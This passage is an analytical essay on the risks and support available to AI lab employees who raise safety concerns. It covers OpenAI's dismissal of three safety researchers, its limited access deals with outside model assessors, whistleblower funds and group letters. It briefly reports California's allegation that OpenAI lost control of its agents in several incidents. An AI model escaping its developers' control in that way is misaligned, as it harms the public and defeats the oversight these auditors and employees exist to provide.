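Former employees, who no longer have OpenAI jobs to lose, spoke more freely. Pamela Mishkin warned staff at every lab that they could lose their jobs at any moment and should think carefully about what they worked on. Girish Sastry said that OpenAI had a habit of giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget. Both were probably thinking partly of Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak that he disputes. Their comments show how people outside the company interpreted the dismissals.

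OpenAI's research leaders wrote that "spirited and highly critical" debates about safety happen there every day, and that they would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Mowshowitz argued that such assurances prove little, because OpenAI would have given them whether or not they were true. He thought staff would be persuaded only by actions that involved some sacrifice by OpenAI, such as setting clear rules and letting critics of the company visibly succeed in their careers.

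Even a small increase in fear of dismissal could outweigh the benefit unknown employees got from the support given to earlier dissenters. The engineer in the first section's invented example faced a cost of $1.75 million if dismissed, and put the chance of dismissal for raising a concern internally at one in five. If the October dismissals raised that estimate by five percentage points, the expected cost of speaking up would rise by $87,500. The support for earlier dissenters had saved the engineer $80,000, and only if they resigned.

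### The agreements with outside assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised them "deep access", including unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with researchers. The company also tied the plan to a voluntary accord it had signed at the White House in September.

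The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR, but it did not. In November, Mowshowitz nevertheless argued in thezvi that the agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The projects were short, the assessors could not read OpenAI's internal chat, and OpenAI limited which staff they could talk to. Apollo was to place six people inside the company for four months, while Transluce had six weeks and could not publish results about models that OpenAI used only internally. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models, but its agreement limited the first phase to a single large training run.

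Korbak, Balesni and Wang reached the same conclusion and said so publicly. They thought the arrangement would make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Altman had already promised the access, so in Balesni's view there was nothing to negotiate.

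Short pilot projects could still be a sensible start, since nobody has yet agreed on standards for such work. Mowshowitz welcomed all four. But OpenAI did not say in November whether it would expand them into what Altman had pledged.

Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protects the company from gossip and may protect staff from being quoted. But an employee who tells Apollo about a problem that left no written record could take a risk without the public learning what they said.

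Wang worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". The assessors could test this by reporting how many staff declined to speak to them or asked to speak without a manager present.

### Jobs, money and lawsuits

None of the three appears to have announced a new job or a lawsuit by late November, but that is less than two months after the dismissals and too soon to judge their prospects. Saunders and Ziegler both found work at METR and later at Anthropic, and specialists in monitoring AI models are scarce.

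The three researchers' equity losses are not public. Korbak and Balesni joined OpenAI no earlier than 2025, so they had worked there for at most 21 months. On a four-year vesting schedule, more than half of their first grants would have been unvested when OpenAI dismissed them. The company's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, so each further year there might have been worth about that much to each of them, besides salary. Because they were dismissed, they could not wait for a vesting date or line up another job before leaving.

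OpenAI does not seem to have stopped the three researchers from criticising it. They published their letter within days and criticised the November agreements six weeks later, so either they signed no ban on criticism or OpenAI has not enforced one. Staff who left before May 2024 had much less freedom to speak out.

Neither the Journal's account nor NPR's mentions a donation, a legal defence fund or an award for any of the three. Their main gains so far are attention and the sympathy of many people in AI safety, some of whom may hire them. Balesni, Korbak and Wang could probably raise money, since Kokotajlo did with a similar reputation. But they seem to want OpenAI to change how it deals with outsiders, which a donor can't buy.

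Their standing also did little to protect their jobs. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they were "deeply sad" and had "championed their voices", a warmer statement than most dismissed employees can expect. If OpenAI's account is accurate, their reputations should not have saved them. If it isn't, they were dismissed unfairly despite co-writing an influential paper, working with the company's chosen auditor and having access to its board.

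### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November, the same day the company announced the assessors. He accused it of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and blamed the Hugging Face attack on an "internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem every major lab had found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the allegations.

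The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not name the three researchers or attribute anything to them. It quotes "current and former employees" of OpenAI as warning of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The quotation matches a public statement by Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so this part of the complaint relies on material that was already public. Christiano published the statement in September, a day after joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

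The state says OpenAI has given it little help. According to its complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents in which it had lost control of its agents. If so, employees who saw those incidents have information that Bonta's lawyers need.

The lawsuit may also make it safer for employees to speak. Saunders had asked the Senate for officials who understood the technical issues and could act on them, and California now has lawyers working on this subject. An employee who told them about a missed warning would be reporting a possible violation of law to the government. According to Bullock, California protects that kind of disclosure, but an employee who told METR the same thing could be fired.

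## Legal defence funds and other help for lesser-known employees

Few lab engineers know exactly which disclosures the law protects. Harvard professor Lawrence Lessig offered to represent Kokotajlo's group for free, but an employee who has had no press coverage can't expect a similar offer.

Four non-profits help lesser-known employees. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) runs a legal defence fund for AI insiders. Psst gives tech workers legal advice and a digital safe where they can store their concerns. The Signals Network supports whistleblowers in any industry. AIWI, formerly OAISIS, helps lab staff work out whether a concern is serious and then refers them to the other three, which have money to give.

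### Who runs them and who funds them

Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator for more than fifteen years, founded LASST in 2024. AIWI's *LASST* sets out the terms of the group's AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund. Current and former employees, contractors and other insiders can apply, as can journalists or relatives who support them. The legal problem has to be in the United States, so a Google DeepMind engineer in London with a purely British dispute would not qualify. Insiders do not have to prove financial need, which suits lab staff whose wealth is mostly in shares they cannot yet sell. The fund can also pay for lawsuits meant to change how companies behave. Some LessWrong users had preferred that use of donors' money to repaying Kokotajlo.

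Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)* lists $100,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, plus $50,000 in matching money. The same database lists about $2 million from the fund, including matching money, to the AI Futures Project, the research group of the well-known dissenter Kokotajlo. LASST may have other donors, but the fund gave Kokotajlo's group about thirteen times as much as it gave LASST, which any AI insider in the country can approach.

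Psst, a nonprofit for current and former tech workers, started in September 2024. Its early appeal on Manifund listed $400,000 from a single grant through the Silicon Valley Community Fund and $16,000 from individuals. A year later it had five employees and a network of lawyers who worked for free or for a share of any award (Jones, 2025, *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*). AIWI's *Psst.org* gives its reach as global, but an older entry, AIWI's *Psst*, listed only the United States and Britain, so engineers elsewhere may want to ask first whether it can help them.

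Psst's safe, which opened in January 2025, is an encrypted online deposit box. Depositors can ask to speak to a lawyer immediately, anonymously if they prefer, or ask Psst's lawyers to do nothing unless someone else raises a similar concern (TIME, 2025). If there is a match, the lawyers contact the depositors and ask whether they want advice. In August 2025, Psst's employees still did the matching themselves, but the organisation was developing an algorithm to do it.

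The depositor loses nothing by waiting for a match, but a match requires a second person at the same lab who has noticed the same thing, heard of Psst and trusted it. Psst does not appear to have published how many deposits it holds or how many it has matched.

Journalists, whistleblowers and lawyers founded The Signals Network in 2017, and it works in the United States and abroad. Its backers include the MacArthur and Knight foundations, The New York Times and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The network's *How we support whistleblowers* defines a whistleblower as anyone who has publicly disclosed, or is thinking of disclosing, a threat to the public interest that they know of through work. A lab engineer thinking of disclosing careless testing would qualify, even if the testing broke no law. But the network's *Impact Report 2025* (2026)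 describes its mission more narrowly, as supporting a "selected group" of people who have contributed to published reports of significant wrongdoing. An engineer who has not yet spoken to a journalist may therefore meet the definition but be a low priority.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) began in early 2024 under Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, two former tech entrepreneurs. Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a long-established German non-profit, hosts it, and several of the people on AIWI's staff page are volunteers. The page does not name AIWI's donors, but one is Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, who gave modest sums and helped with fundraising. Labenz tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, took his worries about the testing to the company's board and lost his place in the programme. In the podcast episode *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, he said he would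 have loved to have such support at the time.

Koch told Labenz that one of the OpenAI whistleblowers of 2024 had helped to develop AIWI's first service. Tyler Shultz, who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, sits on The Signals Network's board, and Psst's board includes whistleblowers from tech and aviation. Earlier dissenters have thus made speaking out a little easier for later ones by giving them somewhere to ask for help, which may help an unknown engineer more than seeing someone else win an award.

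### Whether the LASST fund is open

In April 2026 the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of public-interest technology projects, marked LASST's fund "Inactive". Its entry, *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, gives no reason. In July AIWI's page on LASST still described the fund as giving grants and included instructions for insiders to apply.

AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, which compares the three funders, lists November 2025 as the date of its last change. Its description may therefore have been eight months old by July 2026, which makes it weaker evidence. The directory is not very reliable either. Civic Tech Field Guide's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI)* names Psst as AIWI's parent organisation, although AIWI describes itself as an independent project hosted by Whistleblower-Netzwerk. In May, a month after marking the fund inactive, the directory listed AIWI's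 comparison of the funders as active and repeated that it identified three vetted organisations, including LASST.

The fund is probably still open. AIWI sends people to LASST, so it would likely hear if LASST were turning everyone away, and keeping a closed fund at the top of its list would harm the insiders AIWI exists to help. Alternatively, LASST may have run short of grant money but still give free advice, and a one-word label in a directory would not show this.

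An engineer can email LASST to ask whether it would provide financial support, without disclosing anything confidential. Until LASST answers, it would be unwise to count on its money when deciding whether to resign.

### From a first question to a grant

An engineer might learn that their lab has cut a round of safety testing from two months to one week, but not know whether this is dangerous or illegal, or whom they may tell.

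An engineer who is mainly unsure about the danger can start with AIWI's Third Opinion. OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) announced the service that December. The engineer uses a private computer and the Tor browser, which hides where a connection comes from, and asks a question that reveals nothing confidential. In AIWI's invented example, Tom, whose lab does not publish its safety evaluations, asks only, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" AIWI finds suitable independent experts, passes on the question and returns their answers. It deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

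An expert can tell an engineer how long tests of a model usually take, but can't judge whether one week was enough for a particular model without knowing what the lab tested. To discuss those details, the engineer needs a lawyer, because their conversations are usually privileged, meaning that a court can't force either of them to reveal what was said. The lawyer can also bring in a technical expert under the same protection, and LASST's fund can pay that expert.

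AIWI recommends approaching one organisation first, since each extra person who knows the story adds risk. The engineer should write from a new, encrypted email account and never from a work device. LASST asks for a very general description and a time to talk. The Signals Network asks for a short timeline, the kind of help needed and the engineer's goal, but no documents. Psst takes requests through its safe, where the engineer ticks a box to ask for an immediate consultation.

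LASST, Psst and The Signals Network all allow an anonymous first conversation, but their help can stop there. LASST will not support anyone who obtained information illegally, so its lawyers would have to look closely at the case of an engineer who had copied files. Psst tries to refer people it cannot help to somebody who can. The Signals Network says it represents a person only after sending written notice and signing an agreement with them. It promises confidentiality before then, but that is weaker than legal privilege, so an engineer should ask which one applies before going into detail.

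Each organisation decides case by case whether to give an engineer money, and how much. LASST prefers to pay bills after they arrive, but can pay in advance if necessary. The Signals Network prefers to fund coming expenses, and its application takes a day or two, according to AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*. Applicants need a lawyer for the formal application, and the network's staff can help them find one. The network also considers applicants' assets, so a lab engineer with large savings might get advice but no grant.

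These procedures are quick enough for some urgent problems. OpenAI once gave departing staff seven days to sign its exit papers, and a lawyer from any of the three might have read them in time. Legal advice would have been most useful before the employee signed or spoke publicly. In AIWI's experience, most insiders ask for help far too late.

### What the money covers

AIWI itself pays for no part of the net cost of dissent. The table shows what the other three offer, according to AIWI's guides.

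| Part of the cost | LASST | Psst | The Signals Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost equity | Not offered | Not offered | Not offered |
| Pay lost between jobs | Excluded | Living expenses during legal proceedings | Living expenses, but not long-term |
| Lower pay afterwards | Not offered | Not offered | Not offered |
| Legal bills | Yes, including outside lawyers and experts | Yes, with limits on outside lawyers | Yes, including outside lawyers |
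| Career harm | Excluded | Help with changing jobs | Help with finding work, fellowships or business opportunities |

Psst and The Signals Network can also pay for security and mental health care, which people who speak out may need. The sum in the first section does not include these expenses.

No organisation promises to replace lost equity or salary. AIWI lists no expense that Psst refuses on principle, so Psst could in theory make an exception. But its start-up funding of $416,000 is less than half of the $1 million in unvested shares that the hypothetical engineer in the first section would lose. The Signals Network budgeted $738,000 for all its spending in the year to June 2026, about half of OpenAI's average stock award per employee in 2025.

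Living expenses are also much less than pay. If a fund gave the engineer $5,000 a month for six months, the $30,000 total would replace a fifth of the $150,000 in pay that the example assumes they would lose between jobs. That could still let an engineer with few savings hold out for a fair settlement.

Legal bills are the one cost of dissent that these organisations could cover in full. AIWI puts the usual legal fees in a retaliation case at between $20,000 and $200,000. Some US programmes reward whistleblowers with 10% to 30% of the money the government recovers, and lawyers may take such cases without upfront payment in return for part of the reward. A rushed safety test usually involves no stolen public money, so an AI safety case may produce no reward from which to pay a lawyer. A legal defence fund is therefore more valuable to a lab engineer than to an accountant who has found false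 invoices.

LASST's $150,000 would pay for seven cases at the low end of AIWI's range and less than one at the high end. Labenz guessed that only a few dozen lab insiders would ever seriously consider raising an alarm. If 30 of them each needed $100,000, the total would be $3 million, twenty times the LASST grant. Donors give far more than that to AI safety research, and a fund that already had the money could promise to pay every reasonable bill.

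None of the three currently promises help in advance. The Signals Network warns in its terms that "no whistleblower can reasonably rely on the availability of any support services in advance". Its caution is understandable, since a charity that promised too much could run out of money halfway through a lawsuit. But the engineer has to decide before knowing whether any of the three will help.

### How many people get help

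Only The Signals Network publishes yearly totals. The figures below come from its 2025 impact report and its *289% increase in 2025!* (2025).

| Year | Requests for help | People supported | Supported as a share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 102 | 45 | 44% |
| 2024 | 151 | 40 | 26% |
| 2025 | 556 | 79 | 14% |

The Signals Network helped nearly twice as many people in 2025 as in 2024, but people who asked were about half as likely to get help. Their chances also fell during 2025. The organisation supported 56 people out of 249 requests in the first half of the year, which leaves 23 more out of 307 requests in the second half. Some of the 56 may have needed help all year, which would have left staff less time for new people.

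Money was part of the problem. In April 2025 The Signals Network's support fund was "nearly empty", and the organisation considered cutting services before donors responded to an appeal. Its budget for the year to June 2026 put $105,000 into the protection programme, which would be about $1,300 for each of 79 people. But in 2024 it gave direct financial support to 13 of the 40 people it helped, according to its report *EPIC Support to Whistleblowers* (2025). If the same proportion received grants from the new budget, the average would be around $4,000, enough to pay a lawyer to read a contract but not to fund a lawsuit.

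Few of the 79 are likely to have worked at an AI lab. The Signals Network's *2025 in focus* puts "tech and tech-AI" at 11% of its cases, or about nine people, and that group also covers social media companies, phone makers and the rest of the tech industry. Government accounted for 26%. The organisations in AIWI's guide have supported prominent people, including Peiter Zatko of Twitter and Mark MacGann of Uber, but none of the four cases the guide names came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

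The Signals Network kept 78 of the 79 people anonymous, which may still encourage an unknown employee. Jennifer Gibson, who co-founded Psst, told Jones that many workers hope to share what they know without giving their names and to keep their jobs. An engineer who manages this keeps their equity and does not need to replace it. The published totals do not include how many of the 78 kept their jobs.

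A fund certain to pay the hypothetical engineer's $100,000 legal bill is worth $100,000 to them, but one that accepts 14% of applicants is worth $14,000 on average. The 14% rate is probably too low for LASST, which deals only with AI and has far fewer potential applicants than The Signals Network, where many of the people who write in may have problems it was not set up to solve. But LASST and Psst do not seem to have published how many people they have helped or how much they have granted, so applicants have no better rate to use.

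### Who gets in touch

Three quarters of the people The Signals Network helped in 2024 came to it through journalists, lawyers, former whistleblowers or other partners. This puts engineers without such contacts at a disadvantage, and well-connected dissenters may be over-represented among those who get help, even though the organisation keeps nearly all of its clients anonymous.

*Why requests from would-be whistleblowers are surging* (Rastello, 2026) reports that several people had recently approached The Signals Network because ChatGPT recommended it, and that more US government workers were getting in touch. The network's director, Delphine Halgand-Mishra, warns people not to share the details of their case with a chatbot. Her warning is especially relevant to OpenAI employees who use ChatGPT, because they would be typing their complaint into their employer's own product.

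Rastello, who wrote the article for The Signals Network, offered several explanations for the rise in requests, including more public sympathy for whistleblowers, distrust of governments and growing corporate secrecy. She also repeated an anecdote about a multinational engineering company in Brazil, whose staff began to report more problems when the corruption scandal at the state oil company Petrobras filled the news, although their employer was not involved. If the story is accurate, publicity about one case can prompt people elsewhere to speak up, as supporters of AI dissenters hope. But she heard the story third-hand, and it concerns news of wrongdoing rather than rewards for exposing it.

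The surge in requests may have peaked in the first quarter of 2026. The Signals Network's *This is a wake up call* (2026) counted 220 requests in those three months, more than three times as many as a year before. By about the middle of the year the total was just over 350, according to the network's *Awareness & More People Speaking Up* (2026). That leaves roughly 130 for the second quarter, fewer than the 180 or so that the network's earlier figures imply for the same months of 2025.

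Nobody outside the organisation has checked these counts, and most of the posts that report them are also appeals for donations. A "request" could be a detailed account of fraud or a single confused message, and "support" could be a safe house or a referral to a therapist. The Signals Network wrote in its impact report that it had set priorities so that everyone who needed immediate help could receive it. By the following summer it was telling readers that it could not respond to everyone who wrote. Both statements may be true, since staff decide which needs are immediate, but the people they turned away might have disagreed with those decisions.

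The counts also leave out people who never asked for help, who may be nearly all lab staff. Labenz reported that over 90% of the insiders who answered AIWI's survey could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. About half doubted that they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern, and none were confident that regulators would understand their concerns and act on them. The unanimous answer suggests a small sample, and Labenz was helping AIWI raise money. Even if the true share who could not name an organisation were only half, ignorance would be a bigger obstacle than any fund's rules, because an engineer who has never heard of these organisations won't expect their help.

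Psst's first appeal to donors included money for podcast advertisements and conference talks to tell tech and government workers about its safe. This publicity may help lesser-known engineers more than larger grants would, at least until there are enough applicants to use up the grant money.

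## Employees who speak in groups or without their names

Psst's lawyers can act once two employees share the same concern. In spring 2026, OpenAI staff pressed the company's president over his political donations, and he stopped giving. That July, more than a thousand employees of AI labs signed a public statement about the dangers of their work. Few of the employees in these two cases were publicly known, and none is known to have received a grant or an award for taking part. The cases therefore help show how far acting in a group can protect employees without public recognition or donor support.

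### The July letter

*Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down while its rivals continue, its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

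The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. But Gold (2026) began a CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, by saying that staff had urged the government to slow the pace, and The Straits Times later described the letter as a call for an industry-wide slowdown. Readers of either report could easily think the signatories had taken a bolder position than they had.

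By launch day, 28 July, 1,134 people had signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 a few days later, and the total eventually reached 1,386. So about four in five signed before the public could see who else had signed.

Nearly 400 of the signatories worked at OpenAI, according to the three researchers whom the company later dismissed. OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees in 2025 and has probably grown since, so at most about a tenth of its staff signed. Jasmine Wang, one of the three, guessed that 8 to 10% of all lab staff signed. That would mean the labs employed 14,000 to 17,000 people in total, which is plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone employed more than 9,000. Some of those who did not sign presumably disagreed with the letter, and some may never have seen it.

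The letter's website listed signatories individually, and on 29 July its 1,171 entries matched the total in the headline. It is unclear whether the organisers would have accepted somebody who wanted to appear only as "a researcher at OpenAI". In 2024, six of the thirteen signatories of the open letter on the right to warn withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

### Signing alongside the boss

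Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic told CNN that they agreed with the idea, and Sam Altman said in a podcast interview the same day that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development". An OpenAI engineer who signed was therefore agreeing with the company's chief scientist, chief research officer and, by that evening, chief executive. Signing was hardly dissent, since the signatories criticised no lab's conduct and their employers welcomed the request.

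The letter's organisers, who included the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, had made it easy to sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz admired the wording, noting that it called for preparation rather than immediate action, used "pacing" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", and did not spell out the danger of extinction, so people could support it without sharing his view of the risks.

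Some signatories had serious doubts. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

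Staff at Meta may have taken a slightly greater risk. Meta declined to comment on the letter, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was among the industry leaders who wanted to move ahead at full speed. But Meta's chief scientist had signed, so a junior engineer could point to a senior colleague.

No signatory is known to have been punished for signing. Wang lost her job two months later, but neither she nor OpenAI gave the letter as the reason. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to detect less visible punishment, such as a missed promotion, among more than a thousand people.

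### The challenge to Greg Brockman

OpenAI staff took a greater risk when they criticised the political spending of Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder. Brockman supported Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). The group opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". It spent millions of dollars opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote a state AI safety law and narrowly lost a primary for Congress in June 2026.

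According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, staff at a tense meeting in May pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to explain the company's relationship with the group. The account relies on one unnamed employee, but it is consistent with what OpenAI did next. On 1 June, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed staff a statement that the company published the same day. The statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), said that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI and that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity.

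Two researchers responded under their own names. Jason Wolfe welcomed the statement and said he disliked "a lot of things" he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, who also signed the July letter, thought staff could now show congressional aides a post in which OpenAI criticised the group's tactics.

Ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff on the company's Slack that he felt terrible about the group becoming "so much of a distraction for people here". He and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million of a promised $50 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He never announced this publicly, but The New York Times obtained the message and published it on 30 September (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

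Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, a Semafor article based on internal messages, attributed Brockman's decision to staff pressure. Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from both inside and outside the company. Brockman's own message supports the view that staff mattered, but the timing makes their role less clear. Leading the Future had expected the second $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, so the payment was already late when staff confronted Lehane in May. Brockman also said that month that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. Staff may have settled a decision he was already leaning towards, or they may have been complaining long before May.

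The concession did not stop Leading the Future, which by late October was still spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm had together given it $50 million. Staff had also asked about OpenAI's role in the group, and the answer is disputed. An executive at an affiliated group told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four "corporate funders" with a say, but OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company gave any money.

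Even so, an unknown number of employees helped keep $25 million from a group they opposed. Coxon, with more than 150 million views, had obtained no commitment from Anthropic. The staff could keep pressing Brockman because they still worked with him, whereas Coxon had left. But employees at other labs could not learn from this success until somebody leaked the message more than three months later.

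### Where the donation figures come from

Some OpenAI staff also gave money to the other side of the campaign through Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who want stricter rules for AI companies. WIRED first reported in July that current staff were donating to the group. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) compared those donations with federal filings, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, analysed the filings separately.

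| Sum | Giver and recipient | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million | Greg and Anna Brockman, to Leading the Future | Federal filings |
| $25 million, not paid | The Brockmans' second instalment to the same group | The New York Times, from Brockman's Slack message |
| More than $215,000 | Seven OpenAI employees, to Guardrails Alliance | WIRED, partly from Guardrails itself; filings show $205,000 from two people |
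| At least $428,000 | Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, to two super PACs and three candidates | Federal filings, as Fearn added them up |
| $86,000 | Sixteen OpenAI employees, to Bores's campaign | Mission Local's analysis of filings |

Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society, gave Guardrails Alliance $200,000, about 93% of the $215,000. Wolfe and two other named colleagues gave $5,000 each. Seven donors are too few to show much about the mood of a company with thousands of employees.

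Mission Local also reports that the Brockmans gave $50 million, but that total includes money for MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump, so it is not the full pledge to Leading the Future. If Leading the Future received $25 million, the other $25 million went to MAGA Inc., and staff are not known to have won any concessions over that donation.

Anthropic's staff gave more, but on the same side as their chief executive, so their donations were not dissent. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards, and five of his employees, including Jan Leike, gave it a combined $2.2 million. Daniel Ziegler, who signed the 2024 letter and now works at Anthropic, gave $790,000 to another committee that supported Bores.

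Direct donations to candidates show a similar gap. By the end of March, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, and OpenAI employees had made 162 worth more than $300,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Many of the largest donors seemed to work in areas related to AI safety.

### Employees as donors

Donors had given money to Kokotajlo's organisation after he spoke out, but in the campaign against Leading the Future, employees gave their own money. Cerón Uribe gave $428,000, almost three times the $150,000, including matching money, that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave LASST's lawyers in 2025. Ziegler's single gift was larger than the $738,000 that The Signals Network budgeted for all its work in a year.

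Lab staff could therefore pay for much of the legal help their colleagues lack. Thirty insiders might need $3 million for lawyers, and the five Anthropic employees gave nearly three quarters of that amount to one super PAC. They may reasonably think electing sympathetic lawmakers would do more good, since a law could protect every employee, while a defence fund could protect only those who apply. But a fund could help an engineer this year, and the candidate many of them backed lost.

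The donors also had less to fear than their public opposition to Brockman suggests, because OpenAI said in June that employees were free to give to political causes in a personal capacity. Brockman had relied on the same principle for his own gifts, so the company could hardly object when a researcher gave $5,000 to the other side. Federal filings still make donors' names and employers public, so none of them could give such sums secretly.

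Cerón Uribe told WIRED that donating was an "easy" decision. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that such employees have talent that is hard to replace and "presumably have job security". This description fits a well-paid safety researcher better than a recruiter or an office manager, and OpenAI's dismissal of three respected safety researchers in October suggests that even safety researchers may not have that security.

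Journalists mostly wrote about people who already had some standing. The Next Web treated the names as the main news about the July letter and began with chief executives and chief scientists. A few researchers got a sentence or two in the press because they had posted a comment or made a large donation. The other signatories received no individual coverage that a future employer would notice, and no donor is known to have offered them anything.

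### How numbers protect people

A lab can replace one critic much more easily than 400. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab would dismiss four signers of a joint statement, chosen at random. Each signer's chance of dismissal is 40% if ten people sign and 1% if 400 sign. For the hypothetical engineer from the first section, who would lose $1.75 million if dismissed, the expected loss falls from $700,000 to $17,500.

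The same engineer expected to lose $350,000 by raising a concern alone. Joining 400 others would save them $332,500. That is more than three times what they would save if a legal fund promised to pay their whole bill, and over four times what they would save from the example of earlier dissenters finding backers. For employees without a reputation, speaking in a group may well be the cheapest protection available.

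A lab would probably look for the people who organised the statement rather than choose signatories at random, so the ordinary signatory's risk would be even lower and the organiser's much higher. Outside non-profits can reduce the risk to employees who would otherwise organise a statement by doing that work themselves, as Guidelight and Encode did in July. They can also collect names privately and publish only once they have enough, so nobody has to be the first to sign publicly. Launching with 1,134 names probably reassured people who were hesitating. Donors who fund this work may help unknown employees more than donors who reward a dissenter afterwards, although the employees don't receive the money.

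But large groups work much better for general warnings than for specific ones. If a lab cuts a safety test from two months to one week, perhaps five people know what happened. The lab could easily trace a letter from all five to their team, and 400 colleagues could not honestly vouch for something they had not seen. Psst tries to help such employees by matching those with similar concerns, but a group of two is still easy to dismiss.

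Anonymity also protects a leaker better when more people could read the leaked material. Thousands of people may have been able to read the Brockman Slack message that someone gave The New York Times, which would leave an investigator with little to go on. The OpenAI channel where Mikita Balesni had posted a link to Ryan Greenblatt's proposal had about two dozen members, so a leaker there would be much easier to find. Staff are likely to discuss the details of a safety problem in small channels like that one.

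### Contractors, support staff and employees abroad

The organisers described the July signatories as employees of frontier AI companies. That description leaves out data workers who rate a model's answers for an outsourcing firm, even if they see much of the lab's work. The best-known signatories were executives and researchers, and the OpenAI donors whose jobs are public also worked in research or engineering. So neither campaign is evidence that speaking out has become easier for contractors, cleaners, customer-support staff or recruiters.

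Contractors usually have no lab equity to lose, so they avoid the largest potential loss. But they are likely to have smaller savings, and the lab can stop using them without dismissing any of its own employees. Suppose a data worker earns $2,000 a month and needs three months to find another job. The worker would lose $6,000, which is far less than the engineer's $1.75 million but could leave them unable to pay rent.

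Donor money would help this worker far more than the engineer. A $4,000 grant, about what The Signals Network's budget might allow each recipient, would replace two months of the worker's pay but less than one day of the engineer's total loss spread over a year. The network also checks applicants' assets, which should favour low-paid workers, but LASST covers only legal problems in the United States, which would exclude many data workers abroad.

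Louis Hunt, who resigned as finance chief of Liquid AI over copyright, is a rare example of a dissenter from outside research, but he was an executive. Press honours went to Kokotajlo, a forecaster, and Neel Nanda, a researcher. A support worker who reported that a lab ignored users' complaints of harm would probably interest journalists briefly, but would not fit the lists that included Kokotajlo and Nanda.

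Employees outside the United States signed the July letter, including staff of Mistral, a French company, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*. Some of the signatories from Google DeepMind probably work in London, where it has its headquarters. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the signatories by country.

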